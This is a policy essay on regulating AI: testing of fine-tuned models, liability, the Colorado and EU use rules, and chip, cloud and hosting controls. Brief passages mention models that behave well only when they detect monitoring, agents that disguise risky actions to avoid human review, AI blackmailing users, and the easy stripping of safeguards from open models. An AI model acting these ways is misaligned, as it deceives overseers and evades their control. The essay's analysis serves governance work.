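Suppose a firm with ten employees updates its model every month and tests each update. A basic check that takes one engineer two days would use 24 working days a year. A full assessment that takes four specialists a month would occupy all four year-round, which the firm couldn't afford. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the depth of testing matters more than whether a firm has to test at all.

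A cheaper arrangement would use the work the original developer has already done. The developer could publish the range of modifications it has tested, a standard set of dangerous requests, and the original model's refusal rate on them. A small firm would run the same requests on its fine-tuned model. If the results were similar and its modifications fell within the tested range, it would not have to test further. If refusals had fallen sharply, it would have to repair the model or pay for a fuller assessment. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that a downstream developer might only have to show that its model remains within the original safety case, the documented argument that the model is safe.

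A check of refusals could miss a new ability or a model that behaves badly only in unusual circumstances. It also wouldn't stop someone from deliberately removing safeguards and publishing the result anonymously. But it would help the many firms that might weaken a model by accident, and it would make it harder for them to excuse themselves by saying they didn't know.

### Liability for modified models

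European product liability law may apply to some modifiers that the AI Act doesn't regulate. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to cover software, including AI, and member states have until December 2026 to write the changes into national law. Hacker and Holweg explain that a company becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market. The company can then be liable for death, injury, damage to consumers' property and the loss of their data, but not for a defect in a part of the product that its modification didn't affect.

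Responsibility again depends on the meaning of "substantial." Hacker and Holweg argue that the word should mean the same in both laws, so that a new provider under the AI Act is also a new manufacturer. The effect would depend on which test the courts adopt. A company that stripped a model's safeguards would usually be a manufacturer under a consequence scan, but almost never under a strict one-third rule. The Commission states in its FAQ that its guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so courts have some freedom to choose a broader test for liability.

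National negligence law covers other harms, such as defamation, and can apply to a modifier that isn't a manufacturer. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions in its search engine once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same reasoning to companies that fine-tune language models and ignore warnings about the models' output.

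One proposal for dividing the blame is to run the original and modified models on the same requests. If only the modified model produces the harmful answer at a significant rate, the modifier should pay. If the original does so too, its developer is responsible, and both may be liable if the modification made an existing fault worse. Anyone who has kept the original weights of an open-weight model can repeat the comparison, but the developer of a closed model would have to preserve the old version and let a court's experts use it.

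This comparison does not necessarily clear the original developer when someone else removes the safeguards, because manufacturers can also be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration or misuse, as Hacker and Holweg note. The removal of safeguards is highly foreseeable, since people have done it to thousands of models, sometimes within hours of release. A court might conclude that a developer should have tested its model without safeguards before publishing the weights. It might just as easily hold the person who deliberately removed the safeguards solely responsible.

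Liability gives an established company a reason to be careful, because it has assets to lose and perhaps an insurer scrutinizing its practices. It does little to deter an anonymous person who uploads an altered model and disappears. Even a modifier who can be identified and located could probably pay for only a small part of the damage from a major attack.

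## Regulating deployment and use

Use-based regulation works through identifiable organisations, such as a bank that uses an altered model to assess loan applications. Unlike an anonymous uploader, the bank has a licence, an address and customers who can complain. The law lists the uses it covers, places duties on anyone who deploys AI for them, and lets a regulator punish those who don't comply. These duties usually apply regardless of who trained the model or how much compute the training took.

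### Colorado's law on automated decisions

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It gave developers and deployers a duty to protect people from discrimination by AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, as Mondaq's *New Colorado AI Act Targeting 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Provides AI Compliance Lessons* explains. That law never took effect. The legislature postponed it to June 2026 and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The legislature dropped the duty of care, the annual impact assessments and the deployer's risk-management programme, among other requirements, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The new law mostly requires deployers to explain their decisions and reconsider them on request.

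Suppose a letting company in Denver uses software that ranks the people who apply for its flats. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies if three definitions are met. The software must process personal data to produce an output, such as a score or ranking, for use in a decision about an individual. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The output must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. A ranking that determines who gets a viewing clearly qualifies.

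For decisions made from 1 January 2027, the company has these duties:

1. Before using the software, it must tell applicants about it. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. Within 30 days of turning someone down, it must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played.
3. If the applicant asks, it must explain how to correct wrong personal data and, where "commercially reasonable", have a person reconsider the decision. That person needs the training and authority to overrule the software, and must look at the underlying evidence.
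4. It must keep records for at least three years.

The software's developer has to tell the letting company what the product is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and what its limitations are. If the product contains a general-purpose model from OpenAI or Alibaba, that model's developer probably has no duties, because the law exempts anyone whose component is used in such a system without their actual knowledge.

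Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company that hasn't broken them knowingly or repeatedly will usually get 60 days to fix the violation. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). A rejected applicant can't sue under the new law but can still sue for discrimination under older ones, and the court must then divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. Orrick advised settling such matters by contract under the European rules, but in Colorado a clause that makes one company pay for the other's own discrimination is generally void.

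The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days a week. With that staffing, the department must supervise landlords, lenders and employers across the state, so enforcement will depend heavily on people reading their notices and complaining. A federal court order also temporarily restricts enforcement, and Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) links the delay to litigation involving the AI company xAI.

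Colorado adopted detailed AI rules on 19 November, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A company that refuses a human review as commercially unreasonable will have to justify the refusal with specific evidence. Without this requirement, companies could use the phrase to refuse any review they found inconvenient.

### Europe's high-risk uses

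The EU AI Act regulates uses as well as general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

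A longer list covers "high-risk" uses, which are legal but carry duties. It includes sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing creditworthiness and keeping critical infrastructure safe. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer that deploys such a system must follow the provider's instructions, tell its workers, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also assign a competent person to oversee the system. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart won't prove that this oversight is in place. The employer needs a named reviewer, a clear trigger for stepping in and a record of what happened when the system went wrong.

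The European duties go further than Colorado's by requiring a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk to stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Under Colorado's SB 26-189, the letting company has to explain a bad decision, but it doesn't have to stop using the software, even if the software keeps making bad decisions.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Legal 500 stresses that these dates are fixed, even if the standards are delayed further. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules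 only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities are treated differently. A company with a hiring tool nearly ready in autumn 2027 will therefore have a good reason to launch it before December.

### A rule for one product

A legislature can also regulate a single type of product. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers conversational AI services offered to the public. Operators must estimate users' ages, protect minors, prepare for users in crisis and report to the state every year, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). The National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) lists similar laws in New York, Oregon, Georgia and Nebraska. Even a June 2026 draft in Congress that would have overridden state rules on AI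 development exempted companion-chatbot laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Such laws are easier to write because the legislature has a particular harm in mind, such as a lonely teenager telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, but they can still cover more than the drafters intended. Mondaq's *The Statute Was The Threat. The Rule Is The Invoice* (2026) argues that Colorado's definition also covers a mortgage company's virtual assistant, which would then need age estimation and a crisis protocol. The assistant would also have to keep reminding customers that it is software, a requirement that makes more sense for a mortgage company than the other two.

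| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU banned practices | Eight in force since February 2025, the ninth since 2 December 2026 |
| EU high-risk uses | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with enforcement temporarily restricted |
| Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

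### Responsibility follows control

The basic argument for regulating use is that the danger a model poses depends on what someone has connected it to and whether anyone checks its work. The same model can write a birthday poem or reject a mortgage application.

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the website software Drupal, turns this into a principle for dividing up duties. An AI agent may propose deleting an article from a website, but the website's software determines whether it has permission, whether anyone can undo the deletion and whether a record remains. The people who configure that software could have prevented the harm, so they should answer for those choices. The model's developer answers for training, testing and the decision to release, and a user answers for deliberate misuse. The essay compares this to road safety, where separate rules apply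 to car manufacturers, to drivers and to the bars that serve them alcohol.

This approach avoids several problems with regulating developers. If the Denver letting company runs its software on Alibaba's Qwen, it owes applicants the same explanation as if it had used an American model. Colorado doesn't need Alibaba's cooperation, and nobody has to work out Qwen's training compute. The duties are also the same if a start-up has fine-tuned the model.

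The European ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images, the ninth on the Commission's list, divides responsibility in much the same way. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended to produce such material. A provider also breaks it if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain the material from it. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to produce the material, so a newspaper that illustrates its articles with a badly protected image generator does not violate the ban.

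Applying that division to open models is harder. According to the European Union's explanation of the ban, a provider's safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". The provider's duties to address misuse after release depend partly on whether it published the system openly. But the Financial Times found that people can remove an open model's safeguards within minutes. If a court called that a significant modification because it altered the model, an open-weight developer could do little and still comply. Few open image models would be legally safe to publish in Europe if the court instead decided that a few minutes' work was too easy to be significant.

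Kristian Stout, writing for Truth on the Market in July 2026, also wants policy to focus on the point where a model's outputs lead to action. Stout prefers to target the company that provides access to the model, because it can spot abuse most easily, since it sees who opens accounts, how they pay and what they ask for. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Banning open weights would not have stopped this, because the laboratories were using a closed model.

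The example supports Stout's claim that access providers can see abuse, although the abuse ran to 16 million exchanges, which suggests that providers can take a long time to stop it. It is weaker support for regulating use in general, because Anthropic provides access to its own model, so a duty to police that access would apply to a frontier developer. There is also no access provider to regulate when a criminal runs an open-weight model at home.

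The dri.es essay accepts that control can disappear in this way. It would let a government block a model's release if publication would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July, its author had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but expected that one eventually would. The developer's decision to publish such a model may be the last point at which anyone has control over it, so the essay's own principle supports regulating the developer.

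### What deployers cannot see

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that many of the most worrying dangers arise during training, long before there is a deployer. A hospital that buys an AI system can't inspect the billions of numbers inside it for a tendency to deceive people. They also argue that if an AI system might blackmail or defraud its own user, it makes little sense to put the user in charge of preventing that.

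However, a deployer can respond to a fault without understanding it. Under the European rules, a hospital that notices its AI system behaving dangerously must stop using it and report the problem, and the provider can then investigate. This works for faults that a single deployer can see, but some faults are visible only across many deployers.

A law on discrimination by AI should also give duties to the tool's developer, because a single deployer may have too little data to detect discrimination. Suppose a hypothetical hiring tool shortlists 20% of men and only 17% of equally qualified women. An 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual standard of statistical significance would require results for about 2,600 men and 2,600 women. An employer with 300 applicants a year would need more than 17 years to collect them, while a developer that pooled results from a hundred such employers would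 need about two months. It therefore helps if deployers send the developer information on how the tool performs.

Neither pooling nor reporting would reveal a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of monitoring. Rules for deployers also tend not to cover models that frontier developers use only internally.

Another difficulty is that legislators have to list the dangerous uses in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect advanced AI to make new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity possible, and most legislators have little time to study the existing ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) distinguishes rules that punish a harm after it happens from rules that require paperwork to prevent it. Ball thinks punishing harm after it happens should remain the main defence against illegal uses of AI. Paperwork requirements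 make sense in some areas, but can burden firms throughout the economy without showing any of them what responsible use looks like.

### The Texas job advertisement

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of that burden is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk-management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could have a "material impact" on someone's access to a job, a loan, health care or similar services. Legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed laws with the same basic framework.

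The trouble lay in what counted as a decision. The bill included smaller choices made on the way to a final one, so its effect on an ordinary job advertisement could have run as follows:

1. A business wants to hire someone and advertises the job on social media.
2. The site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.
3. People who don't see it are less likely to apply, so the algorithm affects their access to a job.
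4. The business has therefore used AI in a "high-risk" decision and must write a plan and an assessment for its use of social media.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that an employer might have to do the same after asking a language model to help write the job description. They acknowledge that a sensible judge might reject these readings, but a cautious company would not want to rely on that. They also worry that senior managers would take control of every decision to use AI, even though new technologies usually spread best when many people experiment with them.

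The employer in their example is a small business, but by their own account the bill covered only corporate users too large to meet the federal definition of one. The argument still works for a company with a few thousand employees, which could better afford the paperwork but would have far more advertisements to assess.

Colorado's new law avoids both results. It expressly excludes advertising from the decisions it covers. It also excludes tools that an individual uses solely to draft or summarise information for human review, and a job description isn't a judgement about an individual. The law still covers software that ranks job applications. A more narrowly written law can therefore avoid almost all of the problem in the job-advertisement example.

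With this exclusion, however, people may not find out that an algorithm has disadvantaged them. If an algorithm shows a well-paid job mainly to men, the women who never see it won't apply, so nobody will reject them or send them an explanation. They could still sue under older discrimination laws, but they would first have to learn that the advertisement existed. By contrast, in one of its examples of recruitment software, the European Commission treats a system as high-risk partly because it affects which vacancies jobseekers see.

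Careful drafting also leaves some hard cases. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to summarise 200 applications without scoring them, and the summary leaves out one candidate's best qualification. Colorado excludes summaries unless they contain a ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result, and it is debatable whether an omission is an inference. The August draft of Colorado's rules would have presumed material influence where a manager saw a score and then made a decision consistent with it. The company could rebut this by showing that the manager had exercised independent judgement, which would require more records.

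Small firms have also lost some protection. The 2024 law exempted small deployers from many duties, but SB 26-189 has no exemption for small businesses. Its duties are lighter, so a small landlord may still be better off, but only if the software's developer supplies explanations the landlord can pass on.

### Which harms these rules can reach

Use-based rules work best when a known organisation makes a decision about a known person and has to keep a record. They work less well the harder it is to find the deployer or undo the harm.

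| Harm | Who would have to obey the rule | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Employers, lenders, landlords, insurers | Well, if people learn that AI was involved |
| Harm to consumers | Companies that run chatbots and other services | Well for commercial services |
| Fraud | Mostly the fraudster | Partly, after the event |
| Cyberattack | Mostly the attacker | Poorly |
| Biological weapons | The attacker | Hardly at all |
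| Loss of control | Companies that deploy AI agents | Partly, and only after deployment |

There has been very little enforcement to check this ranking against. Colorado's first law never took effect, its second has not yet started, and the European high-risk duties are a year away. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must publish the number of cases brought against developers and deployers, and how many companies failed to fix a violation in time. Until then, the case for ranking discrimination first is that the duties suit the problem. A rejected tenant with a written explanation knows whom to complain about, and the letting company can't easily move abroad.

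Consumer protection works for similar reasons, as long as a company operates the product. A chatbot operator has revenue to lose and can change the service for every user at once. But if a 15-year-old downloads an open-weight companion model and runs it on a laptop, there is no operator who has to estimate the user's age.

Requiring impact assessments won't stop fraudsters, who already ignore the law against fraud. Ball imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If investigators could deal with 100 cases a day, the first day's frauds would occupy them for more than three months. This may be too pessimistic, since one person could be behind all 10,000 frauds and a single arrest would then stop them, but that person may be abroad. Ball concludes that developers should have some obligation to prevent such harm, because otherwise taxpayers would pay the whole cost of responding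 to it.

Cyberattacks raise the same difficulty, and a single break-in can do more damage than a single fraud. Rules for honest deployers can help a little, for example by requiring a company to limit which files and accounts its AI agents can reach, so that an intruder gains less by tricking one of them. These limits don't stop an attacker from using GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in the company's browser.

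Punishment comes too late to prevent a biological attack, and the threat of it may not deter an attacker who expects to die. There is also usually no legitimate deployer between the attacker and the model. A company that runs the model can watch for suspicious requests, as Anthropic does with Claude, but a rule requiring this would again regulate whoever controls access.

Deployers have more influence over the risk of loss of control than Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument implies. Deployers can isolate an agent from important systems, limit its permissions, and require a person to approve any payment or deletion. These measures reduce the damage from a badly trained agent even if nobody has discovered the fault. They wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved no outside deployer.

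Human approval is also hard to maintain as agents do more work. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each takes a minute to check, checking a day's actions would take more than 33 hours. A company will therefore require approval only for actions it considers risky, and an agent trying to avoid review would have an incentive to make a risky action look routine.

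## Regulating chips, data centres and model hosting

Even someone who ignores every rule on AI use needs computers to run a model, and training one takes many more. Governments can therefore regulate the hardware instead of the model or its user. The United States does this through export controls on chips, which it extended in November 2026 to chips that companies rent.

### Why hardware attracts regulators

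In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) gives three reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Large clusters use so much electricity that outsiders can detect them, governments can deny people access to chips, and regulators can count computing operations. The supply chain is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so a rule that binds a few firms affects nearly every new AI chip.

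Model weights are harder to control than chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the weights can copy them and keep the original. Barnett also points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Hardware rules are therefore much better at controlling who trains a large model than who uses one.

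A regulator can act at several points between the chip factory and the finished model.

| Control point | What the regulator learns | What it can stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Who buys advanced chips and where they go | Sales to some countries, and large rentals to their companies | Law in the US |
| Register of large data centres | Where the big clusters are and who owns them | Nothing directly | US reporting duty revoked in 2025; new versions proposed |
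| Customer checks | Who rents chips, and who owns the renter | Rentals to customers who fail the check | US law for many foreign data centres; a proposal for American ones |
| Reports of large training runs | Who is training a very large model | Nothing, unless the law adds a power to intervene | Law in the EU; US federal duty revoked |
| Features built into chips | How much a chip computes, or where it is | Computation without a licence | Research and proposals |

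### Chip exports

American rules have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but until recently they didn't clearly restrict rentals. A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that two-fifths of China's AI compute is rented. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule against such rentals on 15 November. It took effect four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

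The rule limits how much computing power a data centre outside the United States can provide without a licence to companies from Macau or from 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,832, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of them would exceed the limit.

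At full speed, 758 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in a 16-bit format. If a company got 40% of that speed, it would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to large training runs.

The limit is a much smaller obstacle to running a model that already exists. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold a one-terabyte model, and 758 could run 47 copies at once, each serving many users. The limit also applies separately to each data centre or linked group of data centres. A company could rent a permitted amount from several unconnected ones, since copies of a model don't need to communicate with each other.

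The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand had become the world's third-, fourth- and fifth-largest importers of AI chips. McGuire expects smugglers to move to other countries.

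A larger gap is that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because renting out a chip that stays in the country isn't an export. McGuire calls this a "huge loophole" and predicts that Chinese companies will move their rented computing to American data centres.

The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clearer authority over such services, but Congress hasn't passed it. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, so the first test of enforcement will come in February 2027.

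### Registers, customer checks and training reports

President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report clusters above a threshold equal to about 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times the new rental limit. A register of such clusters would show a government where to inspect, and officials could check it against electricity records or infrared images of waste heat. But climate simulations also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often officials monitoring power would mistake other work for AI training.

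Customer checks give a regulator more detail. Under the November rule, a chip seller must show that it didn't know its chips would go to a data centre serving covered companies above the limit. BIS expects the seller to obtain the foreign data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when a permitted customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a covered company.

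Biden's order also imposed identity checks on the foreign customers of American cloud companies, but it is no longer in force. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which a cloud provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. The provider would not have to read the customer's data or code. A customer could avoid the warnings by using several providers. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations and the first warning came at half of that, a customer could reach the threshold without triggering a warning by buying a quarter of it from each of four providers. A regulator would have to combine the providers' records to notice.

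Those records could also help check reports of training runs. Ansari points out that European, American and British regulators have all relied on companies' own compute figures. Cloud providers already record chip types, hours, power and network traffic for billing. In one set of experiments, software used such signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy.

That accuracy is less impressive when large training runs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the software classifies 95% of each kind of job correctly. It would find 95 of the training runs but also flag 495 other jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false. A regulator could use the software to choose which records to examine, but not to accuse anyone. Researchers also haven't systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

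### Features built into chips

A chip that measured its own work would give a regulator evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's honesty. Ansari compares three designs:

- **Many small locks.** Security blocks spread across the chip each hold an allowance that falls as the chip computes, and the chip needs a new licence when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.
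- **One guard.** A separate processor in a tamper-proof case monitors everything that enters or leaves the chip. Engineers can protect a single case more easily, but an attacker has only one thing to break. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
- **Existing counters.** H100s already count operations to help engineers find faults. Reusing these counters would be cheapest, but Ansari considers them the easiest to tamper with.

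None of these is ready to use as a regulatory meter, and Ansari cites a review that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. By one estimate, development would take 18 months to four years, and the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If manufacturers started in January 2027, regulators could begin relying on the meters between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

Barnett recommends a simpler feature, an always-on location check that the chip must pass to work. This could expose smuggling, but a regulator could know that a chip is in Singapore without knowing who is renting it or what they are running.

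### Measuring what happens after training

*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 companion to Ansari's hardware paper, finds that the European rules, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements all refer to training compute but not to inference, the computation used to run a finished model. Lawmakers designed thresholds when a few long training runs largely determined what a model could do, so it made sense to impose duties at the end of the run. The paper suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers once might now need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons longer or tries repeatedly. It reports no experiment behind those figures, so they are best read as an illustration.

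The paper rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them, mainly because AI companies need it for billing and security:

| What a regulator might want | What companies can do now |
|---|---|
| Amount of computation | Count input, output and reasoning tokens for each request |
| Identity of the user | Link requests to an account and keep logs, for 30 days by default at OpenAI |
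| Place | Record which region handled a request, though not always which chip |
| Limits on use | Cap an account's requests, filter answers or suspend access |
| Proof that the reported model produced the answer | Very little; secure hardware could help within two or three years |
| Energy used by each request | Nothing that companies offer to customers |

The rating "currently deployable" is generous, because it means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator could trust the results. For example, reporting capability test results has this rating, although the company writes the report itself.

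A legislature could use these records to set an inference threshold. In the British tests of hacking ability, each attempt on the simulated network could use up to 100 million tokens. A rule might require extra checks on any account that used a billion tokens in a week, enough for about ten such attempts. But a busy software company could use that many, and a criminal could stay under the threshold by spreading the work across 20 accounts. The threshold would be more useful if the provider also knew who owned the accounts and roughly what they were being used for.

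All of this depends on the company that runs the model. *Beyond Training* considers attackers at three levels of skill and in four roles, including users and the companies that run models. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate when a skilled government runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove restrictions inside a model, but filters that a host applies from outside can survive, so the host matters even when the developer has given up control.

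### The Open-Weight Paradox

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, draws on these technologies to argue that governments should regulate the hardware that runs open models instead of restricting the models. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and is particularly concerned with countries that can't train frontier models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. Open weights let other countries adapt a capable model on their own machines.

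If governments restricted those models without providing a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips and foreign providers. The restrictions might then reduce what regulators can see by more than they reduce the danger. Restricting open weights also wouldn't solve the problem of fine-tuning, since researchers removed a closed OpenAI model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20. Because every copy of a model has to run on a chip, Gomes proposes three starting rules for new hardware:

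1. Chips would produce a signed record of any training run above a threshold well below the frontier.
2. The most capable models would run only on registered machines, with safeguards against unauthorised copying.
3. Chips would periodically prove that they were complying, and would lose some capability if they failed to check in.

Gomes also suggests that machines with no internet connection could check a licence offline and renew it by physical delivery, with inspections where necessary. Older chips would remain outside the system for years, but Gomes compares this to the phase-out of leaded petrol, in which governments regulated new production first.

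The strongest evidence that restrictions push activity out of sight comes from restrictions on chips. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This supports Gomes's general point, but it also shows that people can evade hardware rules. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned public AI tools. This is weaker evidence, because employees who paste documents into a chatbot are very different from people who would evade a ban on open weights.

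The proposed rules also fit the stated problem poorly. Gomes emphasises that removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computation, so the first rule, which would record only large training runs, would miss it. The second rule could work for a closed model, but anyone could download an open model's weights and run them on an older chip that didn't enforce the rule. Hardware checks would give governments useful evidence about large-scale training and deployment, but they wouldn't make it safe to publish a dangerous model while so many unregulated chips remained in use.

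### Where export controls lose their power

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.

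Lawfare reported in a separate article that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights the day after the order. Because the weights were public, no letter could have switched that model off. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

The earliest point at which regulators could intervene is the decision to publish a model's weights. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not for open ones. BIS then thought the benefits of free publication outweighed the risks, according to a passage quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post unrelated to Gomes's paper. The post adds that American courts treat computer code as protected speech, which would make a ban on publication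 hard to defend. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights.

China's government is best placed to act before Chinese models are published. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 40 technologies, many related to AI, and immediately required companies to register certain transfers of them abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* reports that the draft's criteria for models include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten. The controls would not cover access through websites and online services. The proposal could therefore restrict the publication of weights, which a developer can't withdraw, while leaving alone online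 access, which it can. That distinction is sensible for safety, whatever Beijing's reasons for it, but a developer could still publish an efficient model below the thresholds.

American authority over closed models is less secure than the June order suggested. Harvard Law Review explains that the mere possibility of access to controlled technology doesn't count as an export, and that the rules on sharing software with foreigners inside the United States don't cover programs in the form that computers run. Claude's users receive its answers but not its weights. The government might reply that a foreign company could use those answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation, but it would have to convince a court that this makes ordinary access equivalent to handing over the technology.

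After a model's weights are published, export controls can still limit the chips available for running it on a large scale and for training its successor, but they can't retrieve the weights. Just Security similarly argues that, in American policy as a whole, export controls may gain time but no longer determine which country leads in AI.

### Hosts and repositories

Most people who use a large open-weight model don't own enough chips to run it, so they depend on other companies. These companies differ in how much they can see of how the model is used.

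| Company | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Repository, such as Hugging Face | Who uploads a model and how often people download it | New downloads from its own site |
| Model host | Accounts, payments, requests and answers | A user's access, or everyone's access to a model |
| Cloud company renting out chips | The customer, the chip-hours, and the power and network use | The rental, often without knowing which model the customer is running |

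A model host has almost as much control over its own service as the developer of a closed model. It can check customers' identities, filter requests for help with weapons, and withdraw a model that fails a safety test. Its filters work even if somebody has removed the safeguards inside the model. Such companies handle a lot of traffic. According to National Law Review, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens processed in mid-2026 by OpenRouter, which directs users' requests to different models.

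The state frontier laws don't impose these duties on hosts, but Kristian Stout's argument in Truth on the Market for acting through access providers would support them. Stout also argues in the article that governments should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that governments should ban dangerous open models that fail a safety review. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that people share weights around the world within minutes, so an American ban would mainly stop law-abiding users, and compares his objection to a familiar argument against gun control. The comparison is partly right, since a rule can be useful even if determined criminals break it. But copying a file is much easier than making a gun, and a ban would also stop defenders from using such models to investigate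 attacks, as Hugging Face did in July.

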